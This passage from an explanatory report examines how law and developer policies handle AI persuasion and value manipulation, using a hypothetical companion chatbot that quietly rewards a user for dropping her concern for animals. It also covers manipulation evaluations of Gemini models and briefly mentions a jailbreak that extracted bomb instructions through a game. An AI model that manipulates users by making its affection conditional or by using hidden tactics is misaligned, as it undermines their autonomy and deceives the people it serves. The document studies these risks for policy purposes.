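- **Harm:** whether the influence did damage or aimed to. Some commentators treat harm as essential, and others only as something that makes a violation worse.

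How much each factor matters can depend on the relationship. Parents have enormous power over their children and rarely ask for consent, so Shaheed suggests that a court might find a violation by a parent only if there was harm. For software that filters what children see online, a court might give more weight to the imbalance of power.

O'Callaghan and colleagues welcome the report but find that it leaves the boundary between influence and manipulation unsettled. This is a serious problem because the right is absolute. When a right has exceptions, a court can find that someone interfered with it and then decide that the interference was justified. A court cannot justify interference with an absolute right, so the outcome depends on how it defines manipulation. A broad definition could outlaw much advertising and preaching, and freedom of thought would override the persuader's freedom of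 speech every time. A definition narrow enough to avoid this may not cover Hannah's companion. O'Callaghan and colleagues call absolute rights powerful but potentially blunt, and think this may be why courts are so careful about their limits.

O'Callaghan and colleagues consider a standard that would require an influence to be accessible to a person's reasoned thought. It would rule out subliminal messages, but nearly everyone already rejects those and hardly anyone uses them. They see a more urgent need to decide which conscious influences count as manipulative. Hannah was conscious of every joke and compliment and could have thought critically about any of them. But she could not see that the companion was warmer on evenings when she left animals out of the conversation, because the pattern appeared only over months. The companion would pass a standard that judged each message separately,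 so courts would have to assess the whole course of a relationship.

### Brain data and conversation in current law

Chile has gone further than most countries in legally protecting the brain. A 2021 constitutional amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to specially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, then sued the American company Emotiv over its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity. According to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, Girardi had no paid account, so Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud and he could not export them. He also complained that the company retained brain data for research even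 after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented and that its research data were anonymous.

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete his data. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* treats the ruling as proof that the amendment is more than symbolic, though some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the result. It remains unclear how far the amendment covers scores and profiles that software infers from brain recordings. As of April 2026, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate and was still before the Chamber of Deputies.

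The amendment's general wording on mental integrity could arguably cover a chatbot, which is also a product of technological development. The Emotiv case did not test that reading, because it concerned recordings from a headset. The more specific wording on brain activity offers Hannah little help, because her companion never measured her brain.

Four U.S. states have added brain data to their privacy laws. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares how those laws define it.

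| State | In force from | Nervous system covered | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as breathing and pupil dilation, and may bind only organizations that handle genetic data or sell genetic tests |
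| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Does not expressly exclude inferred data |

These laws govern how companies collect and use certain kinds of data, and none of them restricts persuasion. They almost certainly don't cover Hannah's chats. Victory points out that typing also involves nerve signals, so a very broad definition could cover every keystroke, but considers such a rule unworkable. What Hannah confided over eight months probably reveals more about her values than any consumer headset could. Solove (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting brain data alone cannot keep minds private, because AI can learn a great deal about mental activity from data unrelated to the brain.

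The neurotechnology behind these laws is also less advanced than the public debate suggests. O'Callaghan and colleagues discuss a study, cited by Shaheed, that used brain scans to detect suicidal thoughts with 91 percent accuracy. The study included only 17 people with such thoughts and 17 without, all of whom had to cooperate closely. O'Callaghan and colleagues ask whether some of the alarm about neurotechnology is a moral panic. The persuasion experiments, by contrast, have shown that chatbots can change opinions without access to the brain.

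Some newer measures are broader. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes bills that would count information derived from behavior as neural data. In September 2026, California restricted workplace surveillance that uses AI to infer emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Both measures concern what others may learn about a person's mind, so a company could comply with them and still use conversation to change what its customers care about.

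UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, calls on states to prevent manipulation. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* notes that it also warns about products that influence behavior or foster dependency, a description that fits many AI companions. But the Recommendation is not binding and covers only neurotechnology. Article 18 therefore has the best claim of these instruments to cover persuasion by conversation, although it is the oldest and does not mention technology.

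### Hannah's claim in court

Suppose a former employee reveals that a meat producer paid for the companion's behavior. Hannah still doesn't care about hens, but she dislikes having been manipulated and decides to sue. She is already better placed to do so than most people in her position, who would never learn what had happened.

She first has to find someone she can sue. The Covenant places duties on states, so she cannot use it directly against the companion's developer. She could complain to the Human Rights Committee that her government had failed to protect her, but normally only after trying the national courts, and only if her government has accepted the Committee's complaints procedure. The United States has not accepted it. Her best chance may be in a country like Chile, where Girardi brought a constitutional claim against a private company and won.

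If Hannah lives in Chile, she must next persuade the court that mental integrity includes what she cares about, and that the companion manipulated her. Shaheed's factors would help with the second point. The developer would argue that she accepted its terms of service, but Emotiv also relied on consent and lost. The companion concealed the payment and had far more information about her than she had about it. Harm would be harder to prove, since she feels better than before.

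Her case would be weaker if nobody had paid and the companion had changed her by accident. The concealment factor concerns intended influence, so her lawyers would have to rely on the effects alone.

She would also have to prove that the companion caused the change. Campaigners lose interest for many reasons, such as a new job, new friends or exhaustion. Suppose that among 1,000 animal campaigners who use the companion for eight months, 150 lose interest, compared with 100 in a similar group of 1,000 who don't use it. If the companion never keeps anyone committed who would otherwise have lost interest, it is responsible for 50 of the 150 changes. With no other evidence, the chance that it changed any particular one of the 150 is one in three.

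Civil courts in many countries require a claimant to show that her account is more likely true than not. Under that standard, all 150 claimants would lose, even though the companion had changed the values of 50 of them. Statistics alone would be enough only if the companion had more than doubled the number of people who lost interest. Hannah's transcripts might strengthen her case, but the conversations from most evenings would look harmless.

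Even if Hannah won, a court could do little for her. Deletion made sense in the Emotiv case because the wrong was largely in keeping the data. Deleting Hannah's chats would make it harder for the developer to manipulate her again, but it would not bring back her concern for animals. A court could award her money, though it would struggle to put a price on a concern she does not miss. It could order the developer to stop, which would help other users. It could hardly order conversations designed to make her care about hens again, because unless she agreed, the same right would forbid them as another attempt to alter her thoughts.

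The outcome might be different if Hannah were 15 and lived in California. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. If a chatbot service violates the law, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. This partly solves the problem of victims who are content with how they have changed, because a parent may remember what the child used to care about and object. But the family would still have to show that the service broke a specific rule in the law and that losing interest in animal welfare counts as actual harm.

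### Rights as grounds for regulation

Even if few people like Hannah ever win in court, the right can give governments a reason to regulate and guide how they do it. Alegre and Shull point out that the right to privacy developed into detailed rules on personal data, and they want the Human Rights Committee to issue guidance that would help freedom of thought develop in the same way. Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine how their products affect the right and publish what they find. The UN principles behind this advice have no enforcement mechanism, so O'Callaghan and colleagues doubt that companies will follow it voluntarily and want binding law instead.

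Their main example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to fundamental rights. The Act's list of rights is open-ended, so O'Callaghan and colleagues argue that companies should include freedom of thought where it is relevant. The Act also bans website designs that manipulate users' choices. A clearer account of freedom of thought could help courts decide which designs those are and how to interpret the EU's AI Act. But the Digital Services Act was written for services that carry other people's content, so it may not cover an AI companion that only talks to its own users.

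Regulation avoids several of the obstacles in Hannah's case. A regulator can test a companion before it changes anyone's values, and it does not need a victim who noticed the change. It can also use evidence that would be too weak for an individual's claim. In the example of the 1,000 campaigners, no single user could prove that the companion had changed her, but 50 extra losses of interest would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A regulator could act on that difference without knowing which 50 people the companion had affected.

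But a regulator still has to decide which influences are permissible, and a government could abuse that power. Shaheed considers whether states have a duty to create good conditions for free thought as well as to leave people's minds alone. Some of the people he consulted warned that governments could use such a duty to justify propaganda, re-education campaigns and control over communication. A government that protected citizens only from changes of mind it disliked would be locking in its own values in the name of freedom of thought. One safeguard would be to judge only the method of influence, so that a regulator that acts against Hannah's companion would have to act just as firmly against one that uses the same flattery and mockery to turn meat-eaters into vegetarians.

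## Laws against manipulative AI systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers even manipulation that nobody intended, whatever opinion or product it promotes. But it applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and a slow change in what someone cares about probably does not qualify. US states and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots, and the American rules rely heavily on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

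### The conditions of the EU ban

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what a regulator has to show. A company may not sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behavior, or aim to.
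3. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

If Hannah lived in the EU, her companion would probably meet the first condition. The Commission describes manipulative techniques much as El-Sayed and colleagues do, and rewarding Hannah with warmth when she left out the hens fits that description. No human has to have planned the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The one exception is for manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental" when the provider has taken suitable precautions. A developer who had checked individual replies and found nothing wrong might try to rely on this exception.

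Hannah's behavior changed too, since she canceled a monthly donation. The regulator would need good evidence that the companion could cause such effects, and the figures for the 1,000 campaigners might be enough. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but the European Commission lets them consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. The ban covers changes in values only through their effects on behavior. If Hannah had stopped caring about hens but kept donating out of habit, the regulator would have a much weaker case.

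The third condition is harder to apply. According to the Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may be affecting one's behavior, and Hannah had no idea. But when she canceled her donation, she knew exactly what it paid for and no longer wanted to pay for it, so the decision was sensible by her new values. The impairment happened earlier, over months in which she made no particular decision. A regulator would have to treat those months and the cancellation as a single process. The Commission's wording allows this because it extends impairment to the way people form opinions and beliefs, though it mentions the formation of values only when describing subliminal techniques.

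### Slow value change as significant harm

The AI Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and some of its criteria fit a case like Hannah's. It says psychological harm may build up over time and not be obvious at first. It also says regulators should consider cumulative effects and the number of people affected, and that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant.

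But these criteria measure how serious a harm is, so they help only if there is a harm. Hannah is healthy, feels better and saves money every month. The hens are worse off, but the Act covers only harm to persons and groups of persons. The animal charity has lost income. If 100,000 campaigners used the companion, and an extra 5 percent of them stopped giving €10 a month, charities would lose €600,000 a year. But a charity has no right to future donations, so a court might not see this loss as harm.

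A regulator could argue instead that losing one's values to manipulation is itself a psychological harm, because the purpose of the ban is to protect autonomy. But the second and third conditions already cover damage to autonomy. If that damage also satisfied the fourth, the fourth would add nothing, and courts are reluctant to interpret a law in a way that makes one of its conditions redundant. The European Commission also wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Its example of a harmful companion app influences users' feelings and opinions and makes them dependent, and the harms it names are suicidal behavior and danger to others. It considers a companion that merely makes itself more appealing and engaging unlikely to cause significant harm.

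Children have somewhat better protection under Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In its guidelines on this ban, the Commission mentions that exploitative AI could shape children's values and beliefs, but as a step toward physical and psychological harm. Hannah's companion would therefore probably be legal under the current guidelines, though they do not bind courts, which could decide otherwise.

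### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them, so one of Hannah's fellow volunteers could complain on her behalf. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December 2026. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, but that was for breaches of privacy law.

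The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the large models that many chatbots run on. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Its evaluation unit began with 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI labs.

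Developers of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI. The code's definition of harmful manipulation suits value manipulation better than Article 5 does in one way, because it covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behavior and singles out influence over many turns of conversation. But it concerns strategic influence on large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it might not cover an AI companion that nudged each of a million users in a different direction, though it might cover one that nudged them all in the same direction. The code also lets developers define how much risk is acceptable.

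### Proposed EU rules on addictive design

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not this causes significant harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law came into force. A court would have to decide whether an AI companion's tone of voice is part of its interface.

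The proposal treats the choice to keep using a service as a commercial decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). A regulator could therefore examine Hannah's choice to come back each evening, and would not need to rely on the canceled donation. This would make the developer answerable for keeping her talking, but not necessarily for how the conversations affected her values.

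Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. It mainly requires companies to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58 percent of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. Being able to turn the features off would do little for Hannah, who enjoyed her evenings with the companion and saw no reason to change anything.

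Another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, comes closer to addressing her problem but protects only minors. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, chatbots accessible to minors could not simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterward. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, welcomes the move from judging single outputs to judging how a relationship develops over weeks or months, but doubts that anyone can say in advance where attachment turns into dependence.

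The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. This would make it harder to tailor influence to one child. It would not stop a chatbot from being slightly less warm toward every user who brings up something distressing, if training had made it respond that way, because this behavior does not depend on remembering any user. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training.

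### Chatbot laws in the United States and China

American laws on AI companions respond mainly to suicides and to children's use of chatbots. China's internet regulator addressed emotional manipulation more directly in draft measures on human-like AI services, published in December 2025.

| Law | Main duties | Rule on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Remind users at the start, and every three hours in long sessions, that the companion is not human; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | None |
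| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a person; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | None |
| Texas's AI governance act, in force since January 2026 | Various duties, mostly for government agencies | Bans AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime |
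| China's draft measures of December 2025 | Remind users that they are talking to AI; suggest a break after two hours; respond to signs of dependence | Bans "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions; bans making psychological control or dependence a design goal |

None of the three American laws would help Hannah much. She always knew the companion was an AI, and an evening chat may never reach the third hour. The Texas law requires intent and covers only a few extreme outcomes. California's SB 1119 gives the right to sue only to children and their parents.

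The Chinese draft describes her companion's behavior better than any Western law does. The companion exploited her guilt and her wish for company, and a regulator could plausibly call that an emotional trap. But officials would decide which decisions are unreasonable, and the draft also directed providers to train their systems on data that reflect "core socialist values."

### Disclosure duties and their tests

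The EU began enforcing its AI transparency rules on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest must label them. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that the grace period for older systems ended on December 2 and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

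The European Commission expects visible labels to reduce deception and its distorting effects on people's beliefs, though it accepts that some labeled content may still manipulate people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, tested part of this expectation on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, another saw a label attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far opinions moved, how accurate participants judged the message to be, or whether they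 intended to share it.

In conversations, too, knowing that the other party is an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and colleagues had an AI argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories, and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Beliefs weakened about as much whether or not people were told this.

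These results count against labels as a defense, but people were not necessarily wrong to ignore the labels. An AI-written argument can be sound, and a label that made readers discount every such argument would also keep them from changing their minds for good reasons. Labels can still expose a machine posing as a relative or a voter.

Telling Hannah who was paying for the companion and what they wanted would have been more useful. Knowing a persuader's aim may weaken persuasion without preventing it. A chatbot that seems partisan appears to persuade less, but voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their preferences even though they knew the AI's purpose. And if Hannah's companion had changed her by accident, there would have been no sponsor or aim to disclose.

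### The free-speech objection

A law that limits how far an AI may change people's opinions could easily end up restricting argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade best by supplying facts and evidence, so such a limit would most affect systems that give people many reasons, including systems whose reasons are true. People have an interest in hearing those reasons even if the AI has no rights of its own.

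The state would also have to decide which influence is improper. In a statement on the Digital Fairness Act, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the European Commission confuses addiction with attention, and asks whether books and television would also be addictive by the Commission's definition. The AI Act has a similar problem, because its harm condition requires a judgment about outcomes. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and the ban does not apply because the users benefit. Most people would agree about smoking, but a government that thought animal activism was foolish could use the same reasoning to approve of Hannah's companion.

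Lawmakers can avoid much of this by regulating hidden goals, deception and commercial conduct instead of viewpoints. A rule that a chatbot must reveal who has paid to influence its users applies equally to a meat producer and an animal charity. The Digital Fairness Act would similarly require influencers to disclose their commercial intent in each communication. American courts already distinguish commercial deception from other lies. The Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), but states may ban misleading advertising. It is less clear whether a chatbot's words count as speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. The ruling came at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself.

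This reply works well if a meat producer paid for the change in Hannah, but badly if nobody did, because then there was no hidden sponsor and perhaps no false statement. A law could cover accidental manipulation without judging viewpoints by requiring developers to measure whether long-term use shifts people's values in any direction, and to publish the results. Officials would still have to decide which shifts to act on. They could act only against certain methods, such as making affection depend on what the user believes, but then they could not address changes that came about in other ways.

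### Foreign operators and privately run models

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, and a large company with European customers has good reason to obey it. The operators of a covert influence operation have little reason to obey it, because they may be anonymous, have no assets in Europe and be protected by their own government. National law also tends to exempt a country's own security services, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

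The Act also does not cover all uses of models that people can download and run themselves. Article 5 still applies to systems released under an open-source license. But according to the European Commission, a person who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes has no duties as a user under the Act unless the use is criminal. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small, freely available model can be persuasive.

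Hannah could download such a model and run it at home as her companion. No company would see her conversations with it, so none could monitor them for harm. If someone anonymous had retrained the model to discourage sympathy for animals, a regulator might find nobody to fine. The regulator could order websites to remove the file, but the copies on people's computers would still work.

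## Limits set by developers on persuasive AI

Developers can limit persuasion earlier than regulators can, because they choose what a model learns from, which behavior training rewards, what rules the model should follow, which features and uses to allow, and whether to release it. Their most detailed published limits are written rules of behavior and Google DeepMind's threshold for releasing manipulative models. Both handle open manipulation in a single conversation better than a slow change in what someone cares about.

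### Training data on human weaknesses

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), the law professor Martin Skladany wants lawmakers to ban behavioral economics and neuroscience research from training data. The ban would cover findings such as loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), anchoring (the first number people hear pulls their later estimates toward it) and framing effects (rewording the same options changes what people choose). Developers would have to document what they left out and hand over random samples of their data. Governments could try to extract banned material from finished models and pay hackers who succeeded in doing so.

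Skladany argues that developers who filter a model's output must anticipate every trick, whereas they can check a data set before training begins. One hacker got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game. The trick might have failed if the model had never been trained on such instructions.

But persuasion is much harder to remove from a data set than a recipe for a bomb. Novels, sales emails and love letters are full of it, so a model could learn to exploit guilt without being trained on psychology journals. Skladany concedes that AI might discover human weaknesses from the way people talk to one another, but doesn't think this excuses inaction. Experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that formal knowledge of these weaknesses adds little.

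The ban would also make models worse at honest work. Patients may react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate, and a model without information about framing would be less able to present the risks of an operation fairly. It would also be less able to explain why a "last chance" offer feels urgent, or to help someone see how a statistic had misled them. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research and for specialized educational tools cut off from the internet, but these would not help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a biopsy result.

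### Training goals

Deliberately training a model to persuade is fairly cheap. Barnes calculated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats. People could report their opinions after each chat, and the developer could use those reports as a training signal. A developer can decide not to do this, but it is harder to avoid accidentally teaching a model to manipulate.

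Suppose Hannah rates her evenings with the companion 7 out of 10 when they talk about hens and 8 when they don't. Training that raises the average rating will favor replies that steer away from hens, even though the training goal has nothing to do with animals. This can happen even if the companion doesn't understand guilt and its developer has no opinion about eating meat.

Other training goals have similar side effects. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose designers optimized it for the number of conversational turns per session. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) cites preliminary research in which AI models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when those actions could do harm.

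Barnes recommended that developers avoid training on naive customer feedback. They could instead ask users for a second rating some weeks later, which would catch advice users had come to regret but not the change in Hannah, who was still content after eight months. They could also pay trained reviewers to mark down flattery, but the reviewers would have to compare many evenings to see when the companion became more or less warm. Ignoring approval altogether would discard useful feedback, because users also approve of correct answers and clear explanations.

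### Written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. This is one of the document's "red line" principles, which did not change in the October 2026 version, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The five core values in that version include human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

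The new version warns against two mistakes. A model that seeks a user's immediate approval may neglect what the user would want after some thought, while one that privately decides what the user "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs. OpenAI instead wants the model to mention relevant considerations, help the user reflect and leave the decision to them. When Hannah canceled her donation, a companion that followed this rule might have reminded her how much the hens had mattered to her in the spring and asked what had changed.

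Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about the means of influence. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Hannah's companion would fail this test, since it could hardly have told her that it was kinder when she left out the hens. But a model can apply the test only to influence it can detect, and it may not detect a habit it learned from user ratings.

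Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has broken a specific rule, but good character may be more useful in unforeseen situations. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

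Neither document guarantees the behavior it describes. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company uses the constitution in training but that Claude may not always live up to it. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots shifted people's priorities despite instructions not to promote any values.

### Caps on speed and length

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when it had to keep its replies to about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before answering. A developer could impose the same limits whenever a model argues for a position. Compliance would be easy to check, and nobody would have to judge which opinions are acceptable.

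The cap would make each conversation less persuasive but wouldn't limit how many people the model talks to. A capped AI would still be about as persuasive as the coached debaters, and it could talk to a million people at once. The delay could even help a manipulator, because 90 seconds is plenty of time to draft a dozen replies and pick the most persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues' small model did.

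How much the cap would harm honest uses depends on where it applies. If it covered health advice, a patient who needed about 50 words on each of six side effects would have to read six replies and wait nine minutes in total. Corrections of false beliefs would suffer even more, because the evidence against a one-sentence claim often takes several paragraphs. A model that had to be brief might also drop the qualifications that make a claim accurate.

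A narrower cap could apply only when a business customer has instructed the model to argue for something. The developer can usually read those instructions, and the cap wouldn't affect the patient's question. But it would restrict a health agency's vaccination chatbot just as much as a meat producer's. It would also miss accidental influence, which involves no such instructions. Hannah's companion relied on jokes and compliments, most of them probably shorter than 50 words.

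Other limits on features would hurt honest users much less. Toronto Metropolitan University mentions chatbots that respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at what they will miss. A developer could remove such replies without making health advice worse.

### Permitted uses and OpenAI's change of policy

Developers can also forbid customers to use their models for certain kinds of persuasion. OpenAI now relies partly on such bans. It originally tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the framework rated each risk on a scale from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical", the highest level of concern.

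In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The revised version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

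Slow value change fits the new criteria badly because it is hard to measure and not immediate. But it may be impossible to remedy, because the people affected no longer want a remedy. The substitutes govern what models should do and what customers may do with them, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back. Restrictions on campaigning also affect honest campaigners, such as an animal charity that wants a chatbot to give voters accurate information about cages, but they don't rule out a company trying to change what its customers care about.

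Other developers still treat persuasion as a frontier risk. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven such risks.

### Google DeepMind's release threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

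Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs early-warning tests. If the model reaches an alert threshold, set below the real one, the company assesses it more closely. If it reaches the real threshold, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether to release the model.

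Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning makes sense for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but it is less convincing for changes in values, which are harder to notice when they happen slowly.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one application of the threshold. In a study of 610 people in Britain, some participants chatted with a model that was instructed to argue for a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that Gemini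 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold.

A separate test counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. This had little effect on the release decision because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse, so the company relied mainly on how much people's views and behavior had changed. A model could therefore become more manipulative in everyday use without coming closer to the threshold.

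### What the manipulation studies found

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) expanded the Gemini 3 Pro tests to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them read cards that favored one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with one of two versions of the model, both of which had a hidden goal. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other had no such instructions, but did have instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.

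Afterward, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions, charities and products were fictitious, but participants did not know that until the end.

| Topic | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions had more effect; instructions to manipulate helped only to strengthen existing views | More people staked a bonus on their investment plan |
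| Public policy | Both versions had more effect, with no clear difference between them | More people were willing to sign a petition; no clear effect on donations |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more people's views; the other version strengthened fewer | No clear effect |

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only on the topic of public policy. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent without those instructions, but it changed people's views about as much in both cases. A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a model has, and a developer might be able to suppress most such tactics without making honest persuasion much weaker.

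Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but conversations that contained them were less likely to change people's minds. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change. These are only correlations. Appeals to fear may not have caused the failures, since the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

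Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a developer cannot test a model in one country and assume that the results hold everywhere. Participants also found the model less helpful, less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution about health may be one reason. A safeguard that makes a model less manipulative could also make it a worse source of health advice.

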